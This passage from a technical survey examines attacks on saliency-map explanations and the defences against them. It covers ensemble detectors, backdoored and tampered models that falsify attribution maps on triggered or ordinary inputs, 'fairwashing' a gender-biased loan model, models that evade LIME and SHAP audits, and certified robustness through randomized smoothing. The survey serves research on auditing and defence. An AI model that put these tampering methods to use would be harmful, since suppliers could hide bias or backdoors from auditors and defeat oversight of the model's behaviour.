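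3. Combine the five verdicts with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.
4. If the forest raises the alarm, add random noise to about half of the highest-scoring pixels and classify the repaired image with a retrained classifier.

Each detector learns what attacked images look like through one explanation method. The detectors don't compare maps with one another, so the system doesn't need a standard for how much disagreement between maps is normal.

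Wang and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored at least 0.98 against each of eight attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. Each detector used alone scored 0.92 or lower on at least one of them, so combining the methods made detection more dependable. When the attacker prepared the images on a different network, the ensemble's score fell to around 0.8 for five of the eight attacks.

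All eight were ordinary attacks on the label. The experiments did not include images that keep their label but have a false map, or attacks like those of Zhang and colleagues, which try to make the map look normal. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that attackers who know how to manipulate explanations might easily evade detectors that rely on those explanations.

### Fooling one detector and trying the rest

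Wang and colleagues also attacked the detectors, which gives another measure of transfer. They made images to fool one detector and tried them on the others. The table gives the percentage of these images that got past each detector on CIFAR-10. It has no row for LRP because they could not compute the derivatives needed to attack it.

| Attack made against detector using | Image only | Plain gradients | Guided backprop. | Integrated gradients | LRP | Whole ensemble |
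|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 98 | 56 | 53 | 55 | 57 | 34 |
| Plain gradients | 40 | 69 | 42 | 39 | 49 | 27 |
| Guided backpropagation | 47 | 50 | 63 | 51 | 57 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 60 | 60 | 98 | 63 | 28 |

Attacks on one method often mislead another. An attack on the guided backpropagation detector succeeded 63% of the time against that detector and 57% of the time against the LRP detector. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, 93% of the attacks on the integrated gradients detector also fooled the LRP detector, but only 37% fooled the guided backpropagation detector. These methods all belong to the same broad family, so belonging to the same family is not enough to predict how often attacks will transfer between two methods.

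The whole ensemble did better than any of its members, letting through 26% to 34% of images on CIFAR-10 and 33% to 45% on Fashion-MNIST. The images that got through fooled the classifier only about 10% of the time, close to its error rate on clean images (14% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on Fashion-MNIST). Fooling a detector seems to have removed most of these images' ability to change the label.

### An attack on all the detectors together

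The most demanding test gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. Wang and colleagues merged the classifier $F$ and the detectors into one larger classifier, in which each detector adds an extra "attacked" class with the score

$$\big(D_k(x) + 1\big)\,\max_j F_j(x)$$

$D_k(x)$ is positive when detector $k$ flags the image as attacked, and the detector's extra class then scores higher than every real class. To make a false label win, the attacker must therefore fool the classifier and evade every detector in the merged model.

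The next table compares the system's accuracy under this joint attack with its accuracy when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The ImageNet test used only 20 classes.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST, unaware / joint | CIFAR-10, unaware / joint | ImageNet, unaware / joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89% / 87% | 62% / 67% | 73% / 72% |
| CW | 86% / 90% | 74% / 69% | 79% / 83% |
| DDN | 90% / 90% | 71% / 71% | 79% / 78% |

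Wang and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the difficulty of fooling all the detectors and the classifier at once. But knowing about the defence barely helped the attacker, and in three of the nine cases the joint attack did less damage than the attack designed without that knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge could always use the simpler attack instead, so these results suggest that the search for a joint attack performed badly. They provide little evidence of how well the defence would withstand a better search.

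The set-up may explain this. The search ran for 100 steps, or 50 on ImageNet, compared with the 1,500 that Dombrowski and colleagues used for most methods. The attack also left out the LRP detector, whose output still counted in the vote on the two smaller datasets.

The search may also have had no usable direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by smoothing the ReLUs, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so. Integrated gradients is less affected because it multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which changes with the pixel. This would fit the earlier results, in which direct attacks succeeded 98% of the time on the integrated gradients detector but only 63% to 69% on the detectors for plain gradients and guided backpropagation.

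The random forest is another obstacle for an attacker because it has no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no algorithm that could attack a random forest directly. An attacker could still try a search that uses only the system's outputs, like the one Vitrack Tamam and colleagues later used against saliency maps.

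## Tampered models that mislead several methods at once

The attacks so far altered one image at a time, but a dishonest supplier can alter the model instead. ResNet50 has about 25 million adjustable weights, more than 150 times the number of values in a typical ImageNet input, so the supplier has many more values to adjust when manipulating the maps from several attribution methods at once. The supplier also has to alter the model only once, because it then gives misleading maps even for images the supplier has never seen. The main constraint is that the altered model must stay accurate.

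### One model, three false maps

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, built models whose saliency maps are wrong only when a trigger appears in the image. The trigger for bird photographs was a popular photo filter, and for chest X-rays it was a moiré pattern, the faint stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen. The models label ordinary images normally and mostly still give the correct label when the trigger is present. The targeted version of the attack moves relevance to the border of the image, where there is rarely anything of interest, while the untargeted version reduces relevance in the regions that originally had the most.

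They attacked Grad-CAM, plain gradients and VisualBackProp, first separately and then together. VisualBackProp, which uses no gradients, averages each layer's activations into a single grid and multiplies these grids together from the last convolutional layer back to the input. The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which each method was misled, with the separate attack before the slash and the joint attack after it.

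| Network and images | Version | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients | VisualBackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | Targeted | 99.5 / 97.7 | 79.1 / 53.7 | 99.7 / 99.8 |
| VGG19, birds | Untargeted | 98.1 / 95.4 | 59.6 / 82.7 | 96.4 / 81.9 |
| ResNet50, birds | Targeted | 99.8 / 99.8 | 43.5 / 95.7 | 99.9 / 99.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | Untargeted | 99.7 / 98.6 | 47.1 / 71.6 | 77.3 / 81.9 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | Targeted | 83.7 / 96.8 | 75.0 / 79.5 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
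| DenseNet121, X-rays | Untargeted | 88.0 / 96.7 | 63.1 / 96.0 | 99.2 / 99.1 |

The targeted attack on ResNet50 is the worst case for a defender. A single tampered model misled all three methods on at least 94.5% of triggered images, a lower bound that assumes the attack failed on different images for each method. The model's top-1 accuracy on clean images was 80.1%, compared with 81.7% before the tampering.

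Success against plain gradients more than doubled when the attack also targeted two other methods. The increase probably reflects the weakness of the attack on gradients alone more than any advantage of attacking jointly. A supplier who cared only about gradients would have done better with the joint model, which was also more accurate (80.1% against 77.7%).

VGG19 was an exception, since misleading all three methods on this network reduced the targeted attack's success against plain gradients from 79.1% to 53.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 80.6% to 75.0%. Fang and Choromanska write that the joint attack greatly increased success against gradients on the bird models, but this is true in only three of the four cases.

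The percentages also depend on thresholds the researchers set by eye. They watched the maps change during training and set each threshold at the point where the maps looked sufficiently altered. The thresholds differ between methods and networks, so 95% for one method and 80% for another don't show that the first was easier to mislead. Comparing separate and joint attacks on the same method is more reliable, although the paper lists thresholds only for the separate attacks.

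A firm hiding a biased model would want false maps on ordinary inputs, since those are what an auditor uses. Fang and Choromanska also tested this reversed arrangement, in which the correct map appears only when the trigger is present. On ResNet50, the targeted version misled the three methods on 96.7% to 99.8% of ordinary images, but accuracy fell to 76.3%, and on VGG19 accuracy fell to 67.1%. An auditor would notice this loss only if they knew how accurate an untampered model should be.

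### Why averaging cannot recover the true map

Fang and Choromanska did not test an averaged map. But an average is at least as close to the false target as its members are on average, so if every map lies near the target, the average does too. Suppose an image has three regions, with a bird in the centre, and the target is $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. Three tampered methods might return $(0.46, 0.06, 0.48)$, $(0.50, 0.04, 0.46)$ and $(0.45, 0.08, 0.47)$. Their average is $(0.47, 0.06, 0.47)$, which gives the bird only 0.06. Averaging reduces an attack's effect when the maps move in different directions, but here they all move close to the same target. Unequal weights don't help, because any weighted average of these maps gives the centre between 0.04 and 0.08.

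The average does better when the tampering fails to mislead one method. If that method's map puts 0.80 of the relevance at the centre and the other two put none there, the average puts 0.27 there. This may have happened on many of the VGG19 images, but the viewer would still see a map with most of the relevance at the edges.

Looking for disagreements between the maps wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the maps agree. Very close agreement might be suspicious, since explanation methods often disagree on untampered models. An attacker could evade this check by giving each method a slightly different false target.

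### Tampering aimed at one method

A less thorough supplier might tamper with the model to mislead only one method. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) measured how much such tampering also misleads the other methods. The tampered models need no trigger and give false maps on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often each method's map moved to the border across 10,000 photographs.

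| Method the tampering targeted | Network | Grad-CAM misled | LRP misled | Plain gradients misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | VGG19 | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| LRP | ResNet50 | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| LRP | DenseNet121 | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG19 | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |

Tampering aimed at LRP usually misled plain gradients too, whereas tampering aimed at Grad-CAM barely affected either method on VGG19 and ResNet50. This weakens the case for the average that Rieger and Hansen attacked, which included LRP and plain gradients but not Grad-CAM. On DenseNet121, tampering aimed at Grad-CAM misled plain gradients 92.1% of the time but hardly affected LRP, which is hard to explain. Heo and colleagues computed all these maps at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels,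 so the figures may not apply to ordinary pixel maps.

The pattern also depends on the attacker's goal. In another test, the supplier tried to swap the maps for two classes, so that the explanation for "African elephant" would highlight a fire truck in the same picture. On VGG19, tampering aimed at LRP also swapped the elephant's Grad-CAM map in 96.5% of pictures, but tampering aimed at Grad-CAM swapped the LRP maps in at most 1%. On DenseNet121, the swap almost never met the researchers' threshold for any method.

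Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all these models. SmoothGrad was harder to mislead. Heo and colleagues could make its maps look convincingly false only by lowering top-5 accuracy by about 10 points, a loss that a routine test could catch.

### Freedom away from real data

A supplier can change the maps without changing the predictions because real data constrain only part of a model's behaviour. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The score therefore depends mostly on gender, and a gradient map shows this.

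The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes.

For a man with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, in rescaled units, both versions of the model give a score of 0.95. The next table shows each feature's share of the total importance, ignoring signs. Occlusion replaces feature values with zero.

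| Model and method | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, gradient | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Original, occlusion | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Tampered, gradient | 0.1% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Tampered, occlusion | 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Either model, projected gradient | 88% | 8% | 3% |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same scores as occlusion here, because the model's score is a weighted sum. An ensemble of all four methods would therefore clear the bank of discrimination. All four fail because they consider changes that never occur, such as a change in an applicant's income with no change in taxes. If an auditor changed income and taxes together, the score would barely move, and gender would again look decisive.

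Anders and colleagues prove a general version for gradients, gradients times input and a common form of LRP. They assume that real data lie on a curved $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. The model's outputs on the surface determine how it changes along the surface, but not how it changes in the remaining $D - d$ directions. For any target map, there is therefore a second model that gives identical outputs on the surface but produces a map close to the target. The mean squared error between the two maps is at most $d/D$ when both are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

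For Fashion-MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the researchers estimated the surface with 30 dimensions, which gives a limit of about 0.04. The theorem only shows that such a model exists, so they also trained real networks to produce maps showing the number 42. The structural similarity between the maps and the target was around 0.8. Accuracy fell by at most about 0.2 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

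They report that a single model misled plain gradients, gradients times input and integrated gradients in the examples they show. However, their accuracy table lists a separate model for each method, so the evidence that one model can mislead all three comes mainly from pictures. The theory still makes this plausible, since all three methods depend on the same unconstrained directions.

### Keeping only the directions that data constrain

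The same argument leads to a defence, in which the defender keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. Two models that agree on the surface must then have the same map. In the bank's case, the defender subtracts the part of the gradient along $(0, 0.4, -1)$, which leaves $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ for both models. Taxes receive a small score even under the original model, which ignores them, because the effects of taxes and income are indistinguishable in real data.

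With images, the defender has to estimate the surface. For Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional patch through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they trained a network to compress and reconstruct images, and used it to find the directions along the surface. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They describe the estimate as computationally demanding and difficult for larger collections such as ImageNet.

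They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence, by training models to falsify the projected maps directly. On Fashion-MNIST, the projected maps still moved much less towards the target than ordinary maps had, even when the attack put more than twice as much weight on the false map. This is a stronger test than most defences in this field have faced. However, the guarantee holds only for the true surface, and an attacker can exploit any error in the estimate of it.

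### LIME, SHAP and their product

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered records that often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that detect such queries. These classifiers decide by race or gender alone when a record looks real and use a harmless feature otherwise, so LIME and SHAP attribute their decisions to the harmless feature.

The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important. The last column shows how often a model built to mislead SHAP made the same decision as the original biased model.

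| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions kept in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Disguising a model from LIME changed none of its decisions, but disguising it from SHAP changed up to a quarter of them, which partly defeats the supplier's purpose. SHAP was harder to mislead when the disguise used two harmless features instead of one. The sensitive feature then lost its top ranking in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime.

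Some evidence supports using LIME and SHAP together. Slack and colleagues found that models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, while models built to mislead SHAP misled LIME only in some cases. LIME holds up until the model detects its queries fairly reliably, then fails abruptly. SHAP starts to fail when detection is less reliable, but fails more gradually.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) tried to exploit this difference by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the product identified race in more than 80% of cases until the model's detector reached an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.75. Above that score, the product's identification rate fell more gradually than LIME's.

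Multiplying the methods' scores is risky, though. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, the attack changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0. The product is then zero whatever SHAP's score is, so a supplier can hide race by fully misleading either method. A plain average of suitably scaled scores would have kept half of SHAP's score.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the product only on models built to fool either LIME or SHAP, not both, and acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector made for the combination. A supplier could try to recognise both kinds of query, and these results don't suggest that this would be especially hard.

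### Recent attempts to expose or repair tampered models

Tampering with a network's class scores can also change several maps at once. A classifier turns its scores $y_1, \dots, y_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{y_c}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$. Adding the same function $u(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^{u(x)}$, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But it also adds the gradient of $u$ to the gradient of each score. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM usually explain a single score, so all three maps can change together.

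Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) fix this in *DiffGradCAM* by explaining the difference between the chosen class's score and the average of the other scores, so the added function cancels. On untampered models, their maps are almost identical to Grad-CAM's. They then tampered with four ImageNet networks to push relevance towards the border, and measured the mean squared error between each method's maps before and after the tampering.

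| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| EigenCAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM on the score difference | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

EigenCAM finds the main pattern in the activations without reference to a class, and Grad-CAM++ weights the activations location by location. Using the score difference helped a lot on three networks but not at all on ConvNeXt, where the tampering must have done more than add a common function. Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM were also fairly steady on those three networks but worse than Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt. A defender couldn't have known in advance which variant to include in an ensemble. Piland and colleagues describe their method as not susceptible to this kind of tampering, but they don't report trying to mislead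 it directly.

Kadir and colleagues try to remove the backdoor itself. They trace much of it to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using learned numbers. When using the model, the defender replaces these layers with ones that rescale each batch of images by its own statistics. On CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed only the map, the mean squared error between the false and original maps fell from 0.33 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.13 to 0.03 for plain gradients.

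This repair can greatly reduce accuracy. On traffic signs, the model with the backdoor aimed at plain gradients classified 80% of triggered images correctly before the repair and 10% afterwards. Kadir and colleagues also show that backdoors work in networks without batch normalisation, where this repair has nothing to replace. The supplier chooses the architecture, so it could choose such a network. They also tried training with softplus, the smooth function used in Dombrowski and colleagues' defence, but the median rank correlation with the original map stayed below 0.3 for Grad-CAM and a related method.

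Standard backdoor defences did little against the joint attack. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that changes the label, and it found nothing because the attack leaves labels unchanged. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active, but the false maps persisted until accuracy suffered. Smoothing away fine detail in the X-rays worked better, cutting the average success of the targeted joint attack from about 92% to 30% with a modest loss of diagnostic performance. The same treatment hardly affected the photo filter on ResNet50. Fang and Choromanska's conclusion that no defence they tried was effective therefore understates the X-ray result.

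Noppel's 2026 dissertation describes a composite attack with two parts. Poisoned training data create a backdoor that changes the label, and small changes to each image then disguise the saliency map. An ensemble might do better against this attack than against Fang and Choromanska's, because the false map again comes from altered pixels and the attacker must find a suitable change for every image.

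### Which members could help

Averaging methods that use a network's gradients and activations fails if the supplier has prepared the model to mislead all of them. The bank example shows that adding occlusion or Shapley values may not help. But the defender can choose the methods after receiving the finished model. An unusual method may therefore catch a supplier who prepared only for the common ones, as LRP would have caught most of Heo and colleagues' models with false Grad-CAM maps.

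The most obvious methods to add are those that remove parts of the image, such as occlusion. When Heo and colleagues deleted pixels from photographs in the order given by a false Grad-CAM map, the class score fell less than when they deleted pixels at random. Deleting them in the order given by the original map affected the tampered model almost exactly as it affected the original model. The tampered model still relied on the same parts of the image, and occlusion should have shown this. Fang and Choromanska's joint attack included no such method, so it is unknown how well the attack would work against one. A supplier could respond as Slack and colleagues did, by making the model behave differently on images with missing parts.

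The better candidates use only realistic changes. Projected gradients do this, and occlusion would too if it replaced part of an image with plausible content or changed income and taxes together. A supplier can't falsify such a method's map without changing what the model does on realistic inputs, and accuracy tests can check that behaviour. The defender should look at this map separately, because it would count for only a quarter of an average with three false maps.

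## Averaging one method over noisy inputs, and what can be guaranteed

An ensemble can also apply a single attribution method to many altered copies of the same image. Like the averaged map, this defends mainly against manipulated inputs, not tampered models. Its advantage over combining different methods is that researchers have proved guarantees for it.

### SmoothGrad on a deep network and on a small function

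Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to make gradient maps easier to read, and weren't concerned with attackers. They noticed that a pixel's gradient can swing sharply between images that look identical to a person, and reasoned that a local average would mean more than the value at a single point. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradient maps $M$:

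$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_i)$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best on ImageNet photographs, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The procedure also works with other gradient-based methods, such as integrated gradients.

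Averaging over noisy inputs makes the gradient of $\max(a, b)$ less sensitive to small changes in the input. If each feature of the input $(1.00, 0.99)$ receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, $a$ remains the larger feature in about 53% of the copies, so the averaged gradient is about $(0.53, 0.47)$. When the attack moves the input to $(0.99, 1.00)$, the averaged gradient changes to about $(0.47, 0.53)$, while the plain gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$.

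The attack therefore moves the averaged map much less than the plain one, but the ranking still reverses. A heatmap that stretches the scores to full contrast would show the same reversal as before. With only 50 copies, the random error in each score is about 0.07, larger than the attack's effect of 0.06.

SmoothGrad protects the pixel ranking better than the plain gradient does where the gradient fluctuates around a stable average. Suppose a pixel is among the most important in 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker can hide it from the plain gradient method by finding one nearby image among the other 10%, but hiding it from SmoothGrad requires shifting all the copies to a region where the pixel usually matters less.

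### The link between noise and a smoother network

Averaging over noise resembles replacing the ReLUs with softplus, the defence that Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. They prove a link for a network with a single ReLU, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)\right] = \nabla g_{\beta/\lVert w\rVert}(x)$$

The left side is SmoothGrad's map with infinitely many copies. The right side is the gradient of the same network with softplus in place of the ReLU, at sharpness $\beta/\lVert w \rVert$. The noise must follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, close to a normal one with standard deviation about $1.7/\beta$, so more noise corresponds to a smoother function. If $w$ involves several pixels with independent noise, the equality is only approximate, because their summed noise has a slightly different distribution.

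The link holds for the function $\max(a, b)$, which needs only one ReLU. Noise of 0.1 corresponds to a softplus sharpness of about 12, which also gives a gradient of $(0.53, 0.47)$. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues only observed that the two kinds of smoothing produce similar-looking maps. Their bound on how much a softplus network's map can change therefore doesn't apply to SmoothGrad on a network such as VGG-16.

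When SmoothGrad was applied to images altered to mislead plain gradients or LRP, increasing the noise moved the maps away from the attacker's target and back towards the original maps. In these tests, the attacker had not prepared for the noise. Against attacks aimed at the smoothed maps themselves, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing did about equally well, but β-smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass.

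### How a certificate works

A certificate is a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the map by more than a stated amount, whereas an experiment can only show that a particular attack failed. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certificate for the top-k overlap of saliency maps. It adapted randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier's label provably stable by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input.

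They measure a change to an image by the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and call the largest permitted change $\rho$. The argument has five steps:

1. Scale the map so that every score lies between 0 and 1.
2. Average each pixel's score over copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Call the result $\bar{h}_i$.
3. Convert each average to $\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}_i)$, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\bar{h}_i$. A change of size $\rho$ can move this number by at most $\rho/\sigma$.
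4. Compare two pixels. In the worst case one falls by $\rho/\sigma$ while the other rises by $\rho/\sigma$, so the first stays ahead if its lead is at least $2\rho/\sigma$.
5. Rank the pixels. If the $i$-th is certain to stay ahead of the $(2k-i)$-th, at least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels remain in the top $k$.

The third step relies on the scores being bounded. A score between 0 and 1 can be treated as the probability that a coin lands heads, so the average score is the overall chance of heads across the noisy copies. Altering the image shifts the distribution of these copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the average can't change much. Without an upper limit on the scores, rare copies with enormous gradients could dominate the average, and an attacker could change it greatly by making those copies slightly more common.

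The last step is a counting argument. Take $k = 10$, and suppose that the 8th pixel is certain to stay ranked above the 12th. Then at least eight of the original top ten pixels must remain in the top ten after an attack. If fewer did, at least three other pixels would have entered the top ten, and at least one of them would originally have ranked 13th or lower. But the original top eight all stay above that pixel, so they would all be in the new top ten, which is a contradiction.

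For $\max(a, b)$, the certificate guarantees that $a$ stays ranked above $b$ for input changes up to 0.007. This is exactly the distance from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to the line $a = b$, where the ranking reverses. The attack moves the input twice as far. Adding more noise doesn't extend the guarantee here, because it shrinks the gap between the two scores as much as it reduces how fast they change. The plain gradient keeps its ranking over the same distance without any averaging.

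### What the certificate guarantees in practice

A defender can only compute a finite number of noisy copies, so the proof must allow for sampling error. Levine and colleagues require 95% confidence that all 150,528 scores of an ImageNet input lie within a margin of their true averages. With 50 copies, the margin is 0.395. Comparing two pixels doubles the margin, so one would need to lead the other by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, the margin shrinks to 0.031.

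Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad gave no useful guarantee. Levine and colleagues therefore developed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which scores the most important pixels in each noisy copy, for example the top 10%, as 1 and the rest as 0, then averages these scores across copies. A pixel's average is the share of copies in which it was among the most important.

With noise of 0.1 and a permitted change of 0.03, a pixel with 90% of the votes would be certain to stay ahead of any pixel with up to 75%, if the defender knew the exact averages. With 8,192 copies, the sampling margin lowers the 75% to about 67%. With 50 copies, the calculation gives no guarantee.

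This produced non-trivial guarantees for ResNet-50 on a sample of 64 ImageNet photographs, for the top 20% of pixels and a permitted change of 0.03, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size can alter about 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness level each. Ghorbani and colleagues moved every value by 8 levels in their noise test, which is a change of about 12, or 400 times as large, so the certificate doesn't cover the attacks that motivated it.

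A defence may still work against changes larger than its certified size. In an attack on CIFAR-10 images, a slightly relaxed form of Sparsified SmoothGrad kept more of its top pixels than ordinary SmoothGrad did. A variant that averages squared gradients did about as well, although its certificates were close to zero. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee seems loose for larger changes. However, the attack was not especially demanding, since the attacker worked with a separately trained network.

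Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) improved the guarantee in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*. They give each pixel a fixed number of points for its rank in each noisy copy, then average the points. By changing the shape of the noise, they extend the proof to other ways of measuring changes to the input, including a separate limit on each pixel, which many attacks use. In their experiments, the top pixels were about 10% more robust than with Sparsified SmoothGrad, and twice as robust when few copies were available.

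In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) certified the top pixels of CAM maps on traffic signs. The changes they could prove harmless were within a factor of four to five of those that strong attacks needed. This gap is much narrower than the one above, but it applies to a single method on a specialised kind of image.

### A stable map can still be uninformative

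A method that returned the same map for every image would pass any certificate. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) found a real case close to this in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*.

They certify pixels one at a time, for any attribution method. They make 100 copies of the image with noise of level 0.15 and count how often a pixel ranks in the top $K$ percent. If the true share of noisy copies that place the pixel inside the top $K$ percent, or outside it, exceeds 75%, a change to the image of up to 0.10 cannot bring that share below half. The procedure marks such pixels as reliably important or reliably unimportant, with 99.9% confidence, and leaves the others undecided. If pixel values again run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 could alter about 650 colour values by one brightness level each.

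Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods separately on five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs. For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image, so it already averages over altered copies. On ResNet-18, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost no certified pixels.

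To test whether the certified pixels were informative, the researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and computed the saliency map for one class. A good map should highlight the matching photograph. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, computed at the network's last spatial layer, had the highest certification rates but located the matching photograph no better than chance. On ResNet-18, both methods produced nearly the same grid pattern regardless of the image.

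Deleting the pixels in that pattern still sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the damage a grid of missing pixels does to any image. A defender who checked only stability and the effect of deletion could have chosen a nearly useless map.

Averaging over noise may also make the explanation less faithful, because the network may use different features on noisy copies than on the clean image. Stronger noise allows larger changes to be certified but worsens this mismatch. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that earlier certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose a probabilistic guarantee that needs only mild smoothing. It gives more informative results, but it permits rare exceptions, which are what an attacker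 looks for.

Some recent proofs concern a different property. *FAME* (2026) looks for a small set of features such that, as long as they keep their values, no permitted change to the other features can alter the predicted class. Such a proof doesn't show that a slightly altered image would receive the same explanation.

### Voting over pieces of a graph

Sampling error disappears if the defender divides the input into a fixed set of pieces instead of adding random noise. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The explanation is a short list of the edges that mattered most, and the attacker adds or deletes edges.

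XGNNCert assigns every possible edge to one of $T$ groups by a fixed rule and builds one subgraph from each group. These subgraphs would be too sparse to explain on their own, so it pads each one with edges that don't depend on the input. The model classifies every subgraph, and XGNNCert takes the majority label as its prediction. A single attribution method then explains the subgraphs that received this label, and the edges that most often rank highly form the final explanation.

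Each altered edge affects only one subgraph, so an attacker who alters $M$ edges can take at most $M$ votes from a genuine explanatory edge and give at most $M$ to a rival. A genuine edge that leads by more than $2M$ votes is certain to stay ahead. The proof also covers the label.

On artificial graphs whose correct explanation has five edges, the system guaranteed that at least two of those edges would stay in its explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary edge changes. With 70 subgraphs, the share of correct edges in its unattacked explanations was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the original method. On one set of molecules the drop was much larger, from 0.53 to 0.37. Using $T$ subgraphs takes about $T$ times as much computation as a single explanation, though the subgraphs can run in parallel.

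This proof works because the attacker can change only a few edges. An attacker who slightly alters every pixel of an image would affect every piece and could therefore change any vote.

### EnsembleSHAP: explaining a model that votes

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) also relies on votes, but the ensemble is the model being explained. The classifier hides most of the input's features at random, predicts a label from the rest, repeats this many times, and outputs the label it predicted most often. Developers already use such models to resist altered inputs and to detect prompts meant to bypass a language model's safeguards.

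A feature's score is the share of the subsets containing it that the classifier gives the winning label, divided by the number of features. For example, suppose a classifier labels the three-word review "not good film" two words at a time. It labels "not good" and "not film" negative and "good film" positive, so the review is negative by two votes to one. Both pairs containing "not" are negative, so its score is 0.33. "Good" and "film" each score 0.17, because only one of the two pairs containing each word is negative. The scores add up to 0.67, the share of negative votes.

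The model has already made all these predictions to classify the review, so the explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds. Computing ordinary Shapley values for such a model could take more than a million predictions, because each of perhaps 1,000 altered inputs would need its own vote over 1,000 subsets.

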